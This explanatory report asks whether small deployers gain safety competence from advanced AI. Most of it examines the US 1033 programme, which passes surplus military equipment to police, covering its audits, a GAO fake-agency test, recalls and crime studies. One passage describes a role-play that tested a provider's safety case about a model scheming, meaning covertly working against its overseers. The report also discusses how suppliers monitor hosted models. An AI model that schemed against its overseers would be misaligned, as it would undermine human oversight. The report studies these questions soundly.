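# Do smaller organisations gain safety competence when they receive advanced AI?

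## Safety competence, smaller deployers and the ways a capability reaches them

Technology transfer means passing a tool, or the knowledge behind it, from the organisation that built or first mastered it to another. Armies hand surplus vehicles to police forces, manufacturers sell diagnostic software to hospitals, and AI companies supply the same general-purpose models to multinational banks and town councils. The recipient is often smaller than the supplier, with fewer specialists, less money and less outside scrutiny.

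Building a frontier model, a general-purpose AI model among the most capable available, takes a wealthy company and a large research staff, whereas using one takes an internet connection. Researchers and regulators disagree about how much of the builder's safety competence passes to the user with the model, and how much the user has to develop alone.

### The three parts of safety competence

Safety competence is an organisation's ability to use a powerful tool without undue harm. It consists of training, controls and restraint. Training means staff know how the tool works, how it fails and when not to use it. Controls are the rules and records that limit and track use, such as inventories, permissions, logs and audits. Restraint means using the tool only where the need justifies the risk, even when wider use is possible.

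An organisation can have one of these without the others. Suppose a software company gives an AI agent to a water utility with twelve employees in a town of 9,000 people. An AI agent is an AI model set up to plan and take actions using software tools, with limited human direction. This one reads the sensors, schedules repairs and can change how much chlorine the pumps add to the water.

Suppose the company trains two operators well. They learn that a faulty sensor can lead the agent to add too much chlorine, and they take a sample by hand when a reading looks odd. But all twelve employees share one password, and nobody keeps a log of the agent's changes. If the water tastes wrong, the operators can guess what happened but have no way to check. Another utility might keep a complete log and give everyone a separate login, but employ nobody who can tell a dangerous change from a routine one.

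Restraint is also separate from training and record-keeping. A utility manager with trained operators and good logs may still let the agent run the chlorine pumps unattended all night to save a shift's pay. A manager with neither may let the agent draft repair schedules but never connect it to the pumps. The second utility is fairly safe for as long as that manager stays.

Safety competence also differs from skill at getting results. Zoe Stanley-Lockman (2019) warned in *Why the Sky is not Falling*, a commentary from the Singapore international studies school RSIS, that "access does not equal absorption" because many armies would obtain AI but lack the talent, data, computing power and organisation to benefit from it. Hosted models have since lowered several of those barriers, but the utility could get excellent service from its agent for a year and still not know how the agent would behave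 during a flood.

### Providers and deployers

A provider develops an AI model or system and supplies it to others, while a deployer uses an AI system in its own work or products. Both terms come from the EU AI Act, which gives each role different duties. Under *Article 3*, a company that supplies a system under its own name is a provider "whether for payment or free of charge", so giving the agent away does not change its role. A deployer is any person or body that uses a system under its own authority, except for personal, non-professional purposes. The utility is therefore a deployer, although it wrote no code and paid nothing.

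A smaller deployer is one with few or no staff dedicated to safety or security, such as a small firm, town, utility or rural hospital. Total headcount matters less, so a hospital with four hundred nurses and nobody in charge of software security counts as one.

Real supply chains usually involve more than two organisations. The software company in the example probably rents the model inside its agent from a larger firm, so it is both a deployer of the model and a provider to the utility. The terms for these roles vary, which can mislead. *Regulating autonomous and agentic AI* (Reed, Austria and colleagues, 2026) reserves "deployer" for the firm in the middle and calls an organisation like the utility the "user". Its statement that deployers are often smaller and less technically capable than developers therefore refers to the middle firm.

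Their account of who knows what applies under either set of names. The developer knows the model's limits and known failures, but not how people will use it. The middle firm adapts it for the settings where harm occurs. The user understands its own plans best, but may never hear about flaws already found further up the chain. Reed and colleagues give three reasons why this knowledge isn't shared: companies keep it confidential, a supplier may not realise that it has created a risk, or the risk may arise only when two firms' products are combined. At the utility, for example, the software company's program might report a dead sensor as a gap in the data, and the model might fill gaps with estimates. Each design is defensible alone, but together they would produce a chlorine reading that was never taken.

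### Five ways a capability arrives

What a supplier can do after the handover depends heavily on how the tool arrived.

| Route | What the supplier can see | What the supplier can limit | What the supplier can take back |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gift | What the recipient reports or an inspector finds | Uses ruled out in the terms of the gift | The item, if the terms reserve that right |
| Purchase | Fault reports and requests for support | Uses ruled out in the contract or by the design | Usually only updates and support |
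| Hosted service | Requests and answers, account by account | Features, volume and kinds of request | Access, almost at once |
| Vetted access | The same, plus the user's identity and stated purpose | Who gets the capability, and for what | Approval, and access with it |
| Download | Almost nothing | Licence terms, and safeguards that the recipient can remove | Nothing that the recipient has copied |

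These routes overlap because gift and purchase differ in who pays, while hosted service and download differ in whose computers run the model. The agent the utility received for free could therefore be both a gift and a hosted service. Physical goods are the clearest examples of a plain gift. A rifle donated under the 1033 programme, which transfers excess US military property to law enforcement agencies, sends no information back, so the supplier has to ask about it or send someone to look.

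A hosted model runs on its supplier's machines, and every request passes through them. Narayanan and Kapoor (2024), in *AI safety is not a model property*, consider this a notable potential advantage for safety. An analyst can review the hundreds of requests that one account has made, which they consider far easier than building good judgement into the model, and the risk of losing the account may deter abuse. They also noted that developers had published too little for outsiders to know how well such monitoring worked. A supplier sees the utility's requests but not its pumps, staff rota or broken sensor, and developers may see even less when a customer rents their model through another company's cloud. The power to switch a service off can also create a hazard if the operators have forgotten how to run the plant by hand.

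Vetted access means that a provider supplies a restricted AI capability, usually as a hosted service, only to users whose identity and purpose it has checked. It is uncertain how long such controls remain effective. *The Economics of AI Counterproliferation* (Sytsma, 2026), written for the research institute RAND, presents a stylised economic model in which the cost of reproducing a capability falls over time and more actors find it worth acquiring. In that model, access controls delay this spread for a limited period, and Sytsma recommends using that time to put safeguards in place further downstream. The analysis concerns untrustworthy actors, but the falling cost applies to small towns too.

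Suppliers have the least control over a model that the recipient downloads. Anyone can download the trained parameters, or weights, of an open-weight model, then run and alter it without the provider. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) describes the risks of such models as spreading irreversibly once a developer releases the weights, and their safeguards as relatively easy to remove. The EU AI Act defines a recall as getting a system returned, taken out of service or disabled, and the developer of a downloaded model can do none of these without the recipient's help. Downloading also has advantages for the recipient, because its data stay in the building and no distant company can cut off the service.

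### Where safety should come from

Some expect that the few organisations that make a tool can build safety into it. The US cybersecurity agency CISA takes this position on ordinary software. Its *Secure by Design* says that the burden of security now falls disproportionately on consumers and small organisations, and asks manufacturers to ship products that are secure from the start, with logging and stronger login checks at no extra cost. ISC2's *CISA Wants Customers to Shift Cyber Burden to Suppliers* (2023) similarly reports that risk should move from the "least capable", such as small companies, schools and local governments, to the "most capable". A water utility with twelve employees will not hire a security engineer, but its supplier could turn on logging, issue separate logins and set a maximum chlorine dose for every customer in one release.

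Model makers generally have more expertise and money than deployers. According to *Regulating AI Agents* (2026), software suppliers have sometimes pushed risk management onto users who lacked the practical control to do it. Most businesses that build on AI models make products like language-learning apps and customer-service agents. *Comprehensive AI governance requires addressing non-model gains* (2026) suggests that it may be neither feasible nor useful to ask such firms to adopt a frontier laboratory's safety practices, at least beyond what existing law requires. Makers also see some dangers first, and Wang (2026) grants in *Final Authority in AI Governance* that they can block an irresponsible release that downstream users would not detect in time.

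The opposing expectation is that safety depends on the setting, so it has to be ensured wherever people use the tool. Safety engineers have long worked this way. In *Upstream and Downstream AI Safety*, McDermid, Jia and Habli (2025) compare the same humanoid robot in a care home and a factory. In the care home it works close to frail people who move unpredictably, so its designers must limit the force it can apply. In the factory the people at risk are mostly maintenance staff, and the most important protection may be a way to disable the robot's autonomy before they start work. Inspecting the robot alone would not reveal which protection it needs. Narayanan and Kapoor make a similar argument about deliberate misuse. A fraudulent email can read exactly like a legitimate one because the malicious content is on the linked web page, which the model never sees.

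The fullest statement for AI is a 2026 essay, *Why AI safety should live wherever AI is deployed*, by a security practitioner at a software firm. It argues against concentrating safety expertise in AI laboratories, and calls the belief that safety is complete once a product leaves its maker the "factory-gate fallacy". Much of the argument is by analogy:

- In aviation, Boeing and Airbus build the aircraft, but international rules also require a staffed safety-management function at airlines, maintenance organisations and air navigation services.
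- In banking, US guidance from 2011 makes the bank that uses a financial model, and not the vendor that built it, responsible for the risk that the model is wrong or misused. A small bank may scale its checks down, though never to zero.
- In medicine, hospitals and distributors help to detect and report harmful effects of drugs and devices, because trials cannot cover every kind of patient.

The essay also draws on the safety theorist Jens Rasmussen, who argued that organisations under pressure to save money and effort drift towards unsafe practice without anyone deciding to. Only people on site can notice this drift. A model's maker might see the utility's requests change, but would not see that the utility had stopped staffing its night shift.

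The analogies show that regulators put duties on operators, but not that the smallest airlines, banks and clinics then became competent. The proposal also has a problem with scale. The essay suggests that a service affecting fewer than 1,000 people a week needs one part-time owner with authority to halt it, and that anything larger needs full-time staff in a named role. The utility serves a town of 9,000, so it would need full-time staff. Yet the essay puts typical security staffing at 1 to 1.5 people per hundred employees, which would give the utility less than a fifth of one person, and it says that ratio produces poor results.

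Both camps allow exceptions. The essay's author accepts that no number of competent deployers could replace safeguards at the laboratory against catastrophic misuse, such as help with biological weapons. An earlier version, *Why AI safety has to live wherever AI is deployed*, acknowledges that people who want experts in the laboratories do not claim that deployers need no competence, only that one more deep specialist does more good at a laboratory. In reply to Narayanan and Kapoor, O'Keefe (2024) argued in *AI safety is sometimes a model property* that some protections belong in the model and others in the system or its setting, and that blanket statements either way do not help. Wang divides the authority between makers, who decide whether to release a dangerous capability at all, and deployers, who decide whether a particular action goes ahead in their own business.

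A smaller deployer can struggle to apply its provider's safety argument to its own product. In *Understanding as an Explicit and Assessable Component of Frontier AI Safety Decisions*, Barrett, Bloomfield and colleagues (2026) describe a twelve-week exercise in which a small team played the staff of an invented company, RobotCorp. The company makes robots that share a workspace with people, and its chief executive wants an AI agent based on Google's Gemini 2.5 to write their software. The team tried to reuse Google DeepMind's safety case, a structured argument with evidence, which concluded that the model could not cause severe harm by scheming (covertly working against the people in charge of it). They could not apply the argument to RobotCorp because it covered use inside Google and assumed Google's own oversight, which a customer does not get with the model. The team also took "severe harm"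 to mean losses above $1 billion, a hundred times RobotCorp's limit of $10 million, and known objections to the argument remained unresolved. A role-play cannot show how often real deployers have this problem, but the safety case the team examined was real.

Barrett and colleagues want providers to state the conditions under which their safety claims hold and what the customer must do to meet them, as makers of railway and car components already do. Simons, Saeri and colleagues (2026), in *Assessing Company Contributions to Societal Resilience*, list other things a supplier of AI agents can pass on: guidance on keeping a person in the loop, monitoring tools, help during an incident, and terms that limit use in critical fields. Guidance can support training, and monitoring tools are a form of control. Terms of use can forbid the utility from connecting the agent to its pumps, but they have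 little effect unless someone checks that it complies.

### The problem of who applies

Evidence on whether recipients become competent usually starts from a comparison, but simply comparing recipients with non-recipients is misleading because of self-selection. Recipients choose to apply, so they differ from non-recipients before they receive anything. Suppose fifty small utilities take the free AI agent and report fewer contamination incidents over the next year than utilities without it. Each of the fifty had a manager who heard of the offer, filled in the forms and could spare an operator for the course, and utilities with managers like that probably had fewer incidents to begin with.

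Self-selection can also make access look less effective than it is. A utility with a failing plant and two recent scares has a strong reason to apply, and may continue to do worse than neighbours that never needed help. When access is vetted, the supplier also chooses who receives it. A provider that admits only organisations with good security will have secure customers whether or not access improved their security.

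The 2026 essay cites a 2025 survey of more than 670 professionals in 45 countries by the privacy professionals' association IAPP and the firm Credo AI. Nearly 90% of the organisations already using AI were working on rules and oversight for it, against about 30% of those not yet using it. The 30% began this work before adopting AI, and when they do adopt it, they will join the first group with preparations that its use did not cause. Readers could easily mistake those preparations for an effect of using AI.

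Counts of harm are also hard to interpret, because organisations with better controls notice more of it. The essay also cites a 2026 survey by Sinch, a communications software vendor, in which 74% of organisations running AI agents for customer communication had shut one down or rolled it back. The figure was 81% among those with the most mature oversight. The essay's explanation is that mature organisations see failures that others miss, but they might equally run more agents or stop them sooner. A fall in reported incidents after a transfer could likewise reflect fewer accidents or poorer record-keeping.

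Researchers can reduce these problems by following the same organisations before and after the transfer, though a new manager who brings in the tool may change much else in the same month. They can also compare recipients with applicants whom the supplier turned down or put on a waiting list, since both groups wanted the tool. An outside change, such as a law that ends supply to everyone at once, separates the effect of the tool from the effect of wanting it. A lottery among applicants would do this best, but suppliers seldom hold one. Most of these methods work better with records from before the tool arrived, but the organisations with the weakest controls are the least likely to have kept them.

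## Surplus military equipment for US police: eligibility, training and audit

When a US military unit no longer needs equipment, a police department can often get it for the cost of shipping. Congress first allowed these transfers in 1989 to help police fight the drug trade. It made the arrangement permanent in 1996 through section 1033 of a defence act, hence the name "1033 programme". The Defense Logistics Agency (DLA), which supplies the US military and disposes of its surplus, runs the programme.

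Since it began, the programme has transferred equipment that originally cost the military more than $8.4 billion, including $164 million in the 2025 fiscal year, according to DLA's *LESO Public Information*. Some of those prices are decades old, so the totals overstate what the equipment is worth now. DLA's *LESO/1033 Program FAQs* gives a figure of around 6,300 participating agencies for February 2025.

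Most participating agencies are small. In August 2016, 76% had 50 or fewer full-time officers, and about 30% of the state and local agencies had ten or fewer, according to *DOD Excess Property* (2017), a report by the Government Accountability Office, which audits federal programmes for Congress. Small agencies also get heavy equipment. *An Evaluation of the Department of Defense's Excess Property Program* (Davenport, Welburn and colleagues, 2018), which RAND carried out at Congress's request, found that agencies with fewer than 100 officers had acquired nearly two-thirds of the mine-resistant armoured trucks.

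Police mostly receive ordinary items such as hand tools, office furniture and sleeping bags. The strictest rules apply to controlled property, meaning sensitive items that the military may not release to the public, such as rifles, night-vision devices and armoured vehicles. The Defense Department said these made up 4 to 7% of the items transferred. In May 2020 police held 75,227 of the programme's firearms, 1,105 mine-resistant trucks and 391 aircraft, according to the DoD Inspector General's *Audit of Excess Property Issued Through the Department of Defense Law Enforcement* (2020).

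Published counts of controlled property differ widely. GAO counted 388,570 controlled items, with an original cost of $1.07 billion, transferred from 2013 to 2015. RAND counted just over 3,000, worth nearly $775 million, for the fiscal years 2015 to 2017. The average was under $3,000 an item in GAO's figures and about $250,000 in RAND's, so RAND probably counted only large items such as vehicles and aircraft.

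### One rifle, from request to return

A police department that wants surplus M16 rifles must first enrol in the 1033 Program. Even a department with a single officer can pass the three tests in DLA's *Join the 1033 Program*: the agency's main function must be enforcing the law, it must have at least one full-time paid officer, and its officers must have the power of arrest.

The department applies to the state coordinator, whom the governor appoints to oversee the programme in that state. The police chief signs a state plan of operation, which sets out the terms, and the coordinator forwards the application to DLA for approval. The department can then browse the military's surplus online.

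Each request needs a written justification covering who will use the item and how. For weapons, vehicles and aircraft, DLA also asks for documents such as a training plan and an account of how the department will secure the item. The coordinator reviews the request before DLA does, and DLA relies on the coordinator's judgement of whether the department needs the item. DLA checks the quantity, generally allowing one Humvee for every three officers and one small arm of each type per officer, so the ten-officer department could have ten M16s.

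The department pays for shipping or sends someone to collect the rifles from a DLA warehouse, where that person should show valid identification and a signed authorisation form. The department takes the rifles as they are and pays for their upkeep.

For most of the programme's history, police departments have not owned the rifles they receive, because controlled property is on loan and the Defense Department keeps the title. The rifles stay in a federal property database, and the police department must count them every year and certify the result. The state coordinator inspects at least 8% of participating agencies a year. The Defense Logistics Agency (DLA) visits each state every two years and checks serial numbers, aiming to see at least 20% of the state's programme weapons and every such weapon at the agencies it visits. These reviews are small. DLA's *1033 Program Compliance Review (PCR)*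 (2015) records that two reviewers spent five days on Virginia, which held more than 7,000 lines of controlled property, and rated the state compliant.

The department may not sell a borrowed rifle. Under Wisconsin Emergency Management's *LESO Program State Plan of Operations* (2018), it could lend property temporarily to another participating agency with the state coordinator's approval and a custody receipt. When the department no longer needs the rifle, it must return it at its own expense or transfer it to another participant. A transfer requires signatures from the police chief and the coordinator, and a check that the new holder stays within its limit. DLA may also recall property at any time under Missouri Department of Public Safety's *LESO State Plan of Operation*.

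### The certificates, and who trains the officers

The U.S. Code's *Excess personal property* section, 10 U.S.C. 2576a, authorises the programme and requires each recipient to provide two certificates every year.

- **Protocols.** With the authorisation of its local governing body, such as a city council or mayor, the agency certifies that it has adopted publicly available protocols. These must cover the appropriate use of controlled property, the supervision of that use and the evaluation of its effectiveness, including auditing and accountability.
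- **Training.** The agency certifies that it trains the relevant staff every year in maintaining and appropriately using controlled property. Since 2021 the training has had to include respect for constitutional rights and de-escalation of force.

The two certificates nominally cover all three parts of safety competence, since the protocols should both limit use and provide for audits, but the law lets the recipient decide what the training and protocols contain. It sets no minimum hours of training, no test for officers and no list of situations in which an armoured truck is appropriate.

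It also does not make anyone responsible for checking that the certificates are true. DLA says it enforces the programme's rules mainly through the annual inventory, its own visits to the states and the coordinators' visits to agencies. Reviewers look at records as well as equipment, so they could notice a missing certificate, but DLA's description of these visits does not mention watching training sessions or comparing a department's protocol with what its officers did. The local council is better placed to ask about these things because it has to authorise the certification each year, but the law does not require it to have expertise or to inspect anything.

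The military does not train officers as part of the transfer. DLA says Congress settled this in 2015 by making each receiving agency responsible for training its own people. A separate law requires the Defense Department to brief police each year on the help it can offer, including training, but a police department can receive a rifle without taking any of that training.

The Defense Logistics Agency (DLA) teaches the programme's paperwork. Its *LESO Training* page covers the property database and how to certify, transfer and return items. *Battle Creek hosts annual excess property training for law enforcement* (Joy, 2025) describes a three-day event for officials from 35 states, with sessions on searching for property online, compliance reviews and policy changes. Texas reported at the event that it requires every new agency to attend an eight-hour course within six months of approval. Half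 the course covers rules and regulations, and the other half the online search tool.

Even this training has been inconsistent. In a GAO survey, nearly three-quarters of state coordinators said they did not require their agencies to take training in the programme's rules. An official at one local agency had waited eight months for training. Nine of the 13 federal agencies that answered a similar survey said refresher training in using or maintaining the equipment would help them.

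### The agency that did not exist

GAO also tested whether DLA could detect a fake law enforcement agency. In late 2016, GAO investigators invented a federal agency with a false name, staff count, contact person and location. They used publicly available resources to set up postal and email addresses and a website, then emailed an application to the programme office.

Officials replied that the form needed some revisions and that the agency would be approved once it resubmitted. The investigators resubmitted the form in early 2017 and soon received approval. When officials emailed to ask which law had established the agency, the investigators made up a provision and presented it as part of the U.S. Code. Nobody at DLA called the agency or visited its supposed address.

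The investigators could now see and request surplus equipment online. In less than a week, DLA approved the transfer of more than 100 controlled items, together valued at about $1.2 million. They included night-vision goggles, gun sights, infrared illuminators, simulated rifles and simulated pipe bombs, with individual values from $277 to over $600,000. GAO warned that some of the items could be made lethal with parts on general sale. None was a working firearm, but that was the investigators' choice. In *An Investigation into DOD's Transfers of Excess Equipment* (2017), GAO's director of investigations said they had access to the full range of surplus on offer.

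An investigator then visited three DLA warehouses with false identification and false police credentials. Staff at two of them handed over the goods without asking for identification. One site handed over 51 infrared illuminators when DLA had approved 48. That site had not used a checklist for recording the quantity, though another site's paperwork included one.

GAO did not test the route that small police departments use. A federal agency applied directly to DLA, whereas a town's police force has to apply through a state coordinator, who is more likely to know if the force does not exist. Federal agencies made up only about 4% of participants, but they had received a third of the controlled items transferred from 2013 to 2015.

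Oversight of the federal route was also weaker after the handover. A federal recipient took ownership at once, so DLA removed the item from its books and did no compliance reviews. If the investigators had been thieves, no later inventory would have exposed them. Five of the 13 real federal agencies in GAO's survey either did not track the controlled property their field offices obtained or did not know whether they did.

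GAO made four recommendations, and DLA acted on all of them:

| GAO's recommendation | DLA's response |
|---|---|
| Revise how it verifies federal applicants | New procedures in November 2017: each federal agency must appoint a coordinator in writing and sign an agreement, and applicants face a fuller form and closer vetting |
| Make warehouse staff check identification | Staff training in August 2017 |
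| Make staff check the type and quantity of items before release | Staff training in August 2017; DLA said the policy already existed |
| Assess the risk of fraud at every stage | An assessment by DLA's own inspector general |

As part of the fraud assessment, the inspector general's investigators ran seven probes between December 2017 and March 2018 to test the new procedures. GAO recorded that they judged the corrections effective and no further action necessary. Probes are better evidence than a revised manual, because staff at two warehouses had not followed the existing rule on identification. But the investigators worked for DLA, and they tested the procedures within months of the retraining, when staff were most likely to remember it.

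### Missing weapons, spare wrenches and the limits of an inventory

The Defense Department's inspector general next examined what happened to property after delivery, in a 2020 audit of 15 police agencies in Michigan, Ohio and Tennessee. All 15 could cite benefits. The sheriff's office in Knox County, Tennessee, carried out search and rescue with helicopters it could not otherwise have afforded, and the sheriff's office in Allegan County, Michigan, used a mine-resistant truck to end a standoff. But 14 of the 15 agencies also held property that did not support police work.

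Some police departments had taken more than they needed. The department in Selmer, Tennessee, had 18 officers and had received goods from 1,912 requests, including more than 530 wrenches and 30 generators. An official said that about 80% of it had gone unused and that he had stored extra items in case they were needed later, because they were free. By the time of the audit, the generators no longer worked. Thetford Township in Michigan had three officers and had received goods from 144 requests, including a dog kennel, although it had no police dog. The state coordinator had approved the kennel without checking whether the township had a dog.

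Other departments wanted goods to sell. Lawrenceburg, Tennessee, made $43,324 in about five months by selling items such as cots and a truck, and the neighbouring department in Loretto joined the programme partly because it had heard about those sales. The goods were uncontrolled and became the department's property after a year, so it could legally sell them. The rules prohibited requesting goods in order to sell them, but the written justifications had not mentioned that plan.

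Controlled property was monitored more closely, but some agencies still held more weapons than the limits allowed. The sheriff's office in Alpena County, Michigan, had 30 M16 rifles for 16 officers. It had asked to return the surplus in June 2019, but the transfer was still unfinished in January 2020. In Massillon, Ohio, the police department had 49 rifles and 49 pistols for 44 officers, and by April 2020 it had not contacted its coordinator about the excess. DLA officials did not know about some of these cases until the auditors told them.

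The annual inventory was also less reliable than it looked. Three agencies could not find property they had certified as present two months earlier. DLA's visits should catch such errors, but eight of the 15 agencies had never had one. The reviewers concentrated on departments with many firearms, so they could see a fifth of a state's weapons while visiting few of its agencies. In Tennessee they had visited 28 out of 246. Selected agencies got 60 days' notice of a visit and, 21 days before it, a list of the items to produce.

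DLA correctly objected that the auditors' sample was not representative, since they had picked agencies partly for the value and quantity of their holdings and partly because some had exceeded their limits. DLA added that its own visits to hundreds of agencies had found the vast majority compliant. The auditors replied that they had found problems at six agencies that DLA had recently reviewed. Both statements can be true, because DLA's reviewers and the auditors checked for different things. The auditors watched four of DLA's reviews and noted that the reviewers never asked whether equipment was available for officers to use. A DLA official explained that the reviewers were not experts in law enforcement and that the programme did not require them to monitor use.

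A review of this kind can establish that a particular rifle is in a police station's armoury, but not whether officers carried it to a hostage-taking or a street protest, had practised with it, or needed it. The same is true of nearly all the programme's working controls. Serial numbers, signed receipts, limits per officer and recalls help DLA keep custody of the equipment, while the conditions on how police use it are mainly promises that recipients make about themselves.

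Strict custody can even discourage ordinary use. The police department in Madisonville, Tennessee, kept its equipment in storage for the first year because an official feared that items would go missing while the department was still accountable for them. This protected the inventory, but officers went a year without the equipment or any practice with it. The rules on use also had gaps. A deputy in Summit County, Ohio, took a controlled telescope on a private hunting trip. No written rule forbade this, because the agreements banned personal use only of firearms, ammunition and aircraft.

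After the audit, DLA agreed to ask at each review whether property was readily available for use, to prioritise agencies it had not visited for six years, and to raise the share of agencies that coordinators inspect each year from 5% to 8%. Asking about availability would have revealed the problem with Selmer's wrenches, but not whether a department sends an armoured truck to serve routine warrants.

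### Restriction, suspension and termination

DLA has three penalties for a department or a whole state that breaks the rules. Restriction stops it receiving a particular kind of item, or all controlled property, for a set period. Suspension stops it receiving anything. Termination removes it from the programme and requires it to give up all its controlled property at its own expense.

DLA suspended agencies 268 times and terminated them 24 times in fiscal years 2014 to 2016, according to RAND, most often over missing weapons, long-running disputes about them, or lack of compliance. Between fiscal years 2017 and 2020, according to the DoD Inspector General, DLA restricted three states and 79 agencies for reasons including missing weapons, theft and abuse, and suspended one state. These figures don't measure how common losses were, because a department that nobody visits is less likely to lose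 its place in the programme.

One process links the penalties to police conduct. DLA consults the Justice Department about agencies under investigation or under a consent decree, a court-supervised agreement to reform, and commonly places those with active decrees on restricted status. The supplier then acts on a finding about conduct, but another body must first make that finding, and does so only for the few departments that federal lawyers investigate. Coordinators must also look into alleged misuse of property, but only if somebody makes an allegation.

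Davenport and colleagues judged the programme by its legal purpose and rated it well. They found it efficient, responsive to oversight and faithful to what Congress intended. They also concluded that good management was unlikely to settle the complaint that it militarises the police, because DLA has no authority to decide what degree of militarisation is appropriate. They offered three options:

- keep the programme as it was
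- stop emphasising drug, border and terrorism work, and make DLA something other than the first source of controversial equipment, which would cost poorer departments more
- move approval and oversight of controlled equipment to another body, most likely the Justice Department, which is better placed to judge the effect on policing

The last option addresses the gap directly because it would give the decision to people who know something about police work. In its reply to the 2020 audit, DLA itself cited RAND's finding that the Defense Department lacked the expertise to judge what equipment suits a police force, and used it to defend leaving that judgement to state coordinators.

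### Conditions that changed with the president

After the 2014 protests in Ferguson, Missouri, many Americans asked where the armoured vehicles on the city's streets had come from. Since then, successive presidents have tightened and loosened the rules on surplus military equipment for police by executive order, and Congress has changed the law twice.

| Date | Measure | Main change | Recalls that followed |
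|---|---|---|---|
| January 2015 | Executive Order 13688 | Led to a ban on tracked armoured vehicles, grenade launchers, bayonets and large-calibre firearms, and to more paperwork for other sensitive items | 126 tracked vehicles, 138 grenade launchers, 1,623 bayonets |
| November 2015 | Act of Congress | Annual certificates on protocols, local approval and training | None |
| August 2017 | Executive Order 13809 | Revoked the 2015 order; tracked vehicles and bayonets became available again | None |
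| January 2021 | Act of Congress | Banned bayonets, most grenades, weaponised tracked vehicles and weaponised drones; added rights and de-escalation to training | 63 bayonets |
| May 2022 | Executive Order 14074 | Banned silencers, confined armoured vehicles to listed emergencies and required public notice of requests | 240 silencers |
| January 2025 | Executive Order 14148 | Revoked the 2022 order | None |
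| April 2025 | Executive Order 14288 | Ordered an increase in the supply of surplus military equipment to police | None |

The 2015 rules required more of applicants than DLA had before. Wisconsin Emergency Management required proof that the city council or mayor had approved the request, the department's policies on deploying the equipment, training certificates, and disclosure of any similar application to another federal agency. The order's bans had limited effect because the Defense Department already refused to transfer most of the listed items. DLA had stopped issuing grenade launchers in 1999, and the 138 it recalled had been issued before then.

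The recalls show that a supplier that lends equipment can get it back. The Defense Logistics Agency had recovered all the newly banned items by April 2016, about a year after the ban. Researchers have used this recall to study the equipment's effects on crime and police violence.

Neither of the restrictive orders lasted three years. The January 2025 order revoked the 2022 one, and by 5 February DLA had told the states, updated its computer systems and dropped the extra conditions. Silencers came off the banned list, and departments no longer had to certify that they would keep armoured vehicles for emergencies. That certificate had been one of the few conditions to specify when police could use an item. The conditions that Congress wrote into law in 2015 and 2021 stayed in force through each change of president and were still in the U.S. Code in August 2026.

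### The position in 2026

The April 2025 order led DLA to propose seven changes, and it had carried out at least three by June 2026. *Removing roadblocks* (Joy, 2026), an article in DLA's own magazine, described them. Since August 2025, police requests have ranked above those of the other special programmes with early access to surplus, such as those for firefighters and schools. Since October 2025, departments have owned most uncontrolled goods as soon as they receive them, instead of after a year. This saves a year of record-keeping, but a DLA official had told the 2020 auditors that the one-year wait was there to deter departments from requesting goods just to sell them.

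The third change is that DLA has begun to give local police ownership of small arms they hold. In March 2026 it transferred title to two small arms to the Alpena County Sheriff's Office in Michigan, the first time it had done so for any non-federal force. The 2020 audit had found that this office had nearly two rifles for every officer. Clawson, also in Michigan, received title to 17 small arms in April. DLA is using the state as a trial for a wider policy, which could extend to the roughly 40,000 small arms held by police departments across the country.

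Michigan's coordinator, Larry Goerge, called this a huge benefit, because departments can treat the weapons like those they bought and no longer have to report damage or modifications. It should save a ten-officer department a lot of work. A police force that already buys and keeps its own rifles also may not need a federal agency to count a few more. But the conditions that DLA could enforce were the annual count, the duty to return the weapon and the threat of recall, and all three depended on federal ownership.

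DLA says accountability for controlled property is still its highest priority. Its programme office also hopes to spend less time going through inventories and more time helping departments use the system. But in February the office reported that poor visibility of past and current transfers created a risk of improper allocation. The report appears in DPAS's *Property Allocation Research* (2026), a request for new functions in the military's property software. The office cited the 2020 audit and the 2025 order to supply more equipment as reasons for the request.

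## Surplus military equipment for US police: effects on crime and use of force

DLA's reviews do not measure whether the equipment reduces crime or protects officers, or whether police who receive it kill more people. Outside researchers have tried to measure these effects, mainly since 2014, when journalists obtained the programme's inventory. Several early findings did not hold up when the inventory was examined more closely.

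### The 2017 papers that found benefits

When the Trump administration lifted limits on surplus military equipment for police in August 2017, Attorney General Jeff Sessions said studies had shown that the equipment reduced crime, assaults on officers and complaints against them. He was relying on two papers in the same issue of an economics journal, as Ayse Eldes and Kenneth Lowande explained in the politics publication Good Authority (2020).

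*Police officer on the frontline or a soldier?* (Bove and Gavrilova, 2017) uses records of more than 176,000 transfers of surplus military equipment to about 8,000 police agencies between 2006 and 2012. It adds up the transfers by county and compares the totals with crime statistics. The average county received equipment worth about $58,000 a year, at the price the military originally paid.

A simple comparison showed no relationship between equipment and crime. But counties where crime is rising may ask for more equipment, which could hide a real benefit. Bove and Gavrilova therefore used an instrumental variable, something that changes how much equipment a county receives and can affect its crime only through that equipment.

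Bove and Gavrilova began with national military spending, which no county's crime rate causes. When the United States spends heavily on a war, its forces build up more surplus, and more of it reaches police the following year. Spending in a given year is the same for the whole country, so to get a figure that differs between counties, they multiplied it by the share of the seven years in which each county had received any equipment. A county with deliveries in six years got a weight of 6/7, and a county with deliveries in one year got 1/7. After a year of heavy spending, the first county should receive much more extra equipment than the second. If its crime then falls further, they attribute the difference to the equipment.

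On this basis, 10% more equipment by value led to 5.9 fewer crimes per 100,000 residents, or 0.24% of the average rate. Robbery, assault, burglary and theft fell, while homicide did not detectably change. Police did not make more arrests, so Bove and Gavrilova inferred that the equipment deterred crime. They put the social benefit of an extra $5,800 of equipment at about $112,000. That benefit is per 100,000 residents, while the cost is per county, so a county of 20,000 people would gain about a fifth as much.

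Bove and Gavrilova's results for different kinds of equipment fit the deterrence explanation badly. The largest fall in crime, almost seven offences for a 10% increase, came from a residual category that included office supplies, furniture and plumbing parts. They suggested that office equipment might free officers to go on patrol. Alternatively, counties that often order surplus furniture may differ from others in ways that the method did not remove. Military spending was also a poor predictor of which counties received weapons, so the results provide little evidence about the effects of rifles.

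*Peacekeeping Force* (Harris, Park and colleagues, 2017) covers only tactical items (weapons, optics and vehicles). It also uses an instrumental variable, based partly on the cost of collecting equipment. Police pay for transport, so a department far from a storage site has less reason to order a truck. The study reported fewer complaints from citizens, fewer assaults on officers, more drug arrests and no increase in deaths of suspects. A University of Tennessee press release by Mccoy (2017) presented this as evidence that the equipment does not make police more aggressive. But Harris and colleagues pointed out that people may complain less because the equipment intimidates them.

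### Killings by police in four states

By contrast, *Militarization and police violence* (Delehanty, Mewhirter and colleagues, 2017) found that counties that received more surplus equipment had more killings by police, and larger increases in killings from one year to the next. The study covered Connecticut, Maine, Nevada and New Hampshire from 2006 to 2014, and allowed for differences in wealth, racial make-up, drug use and violent crime.

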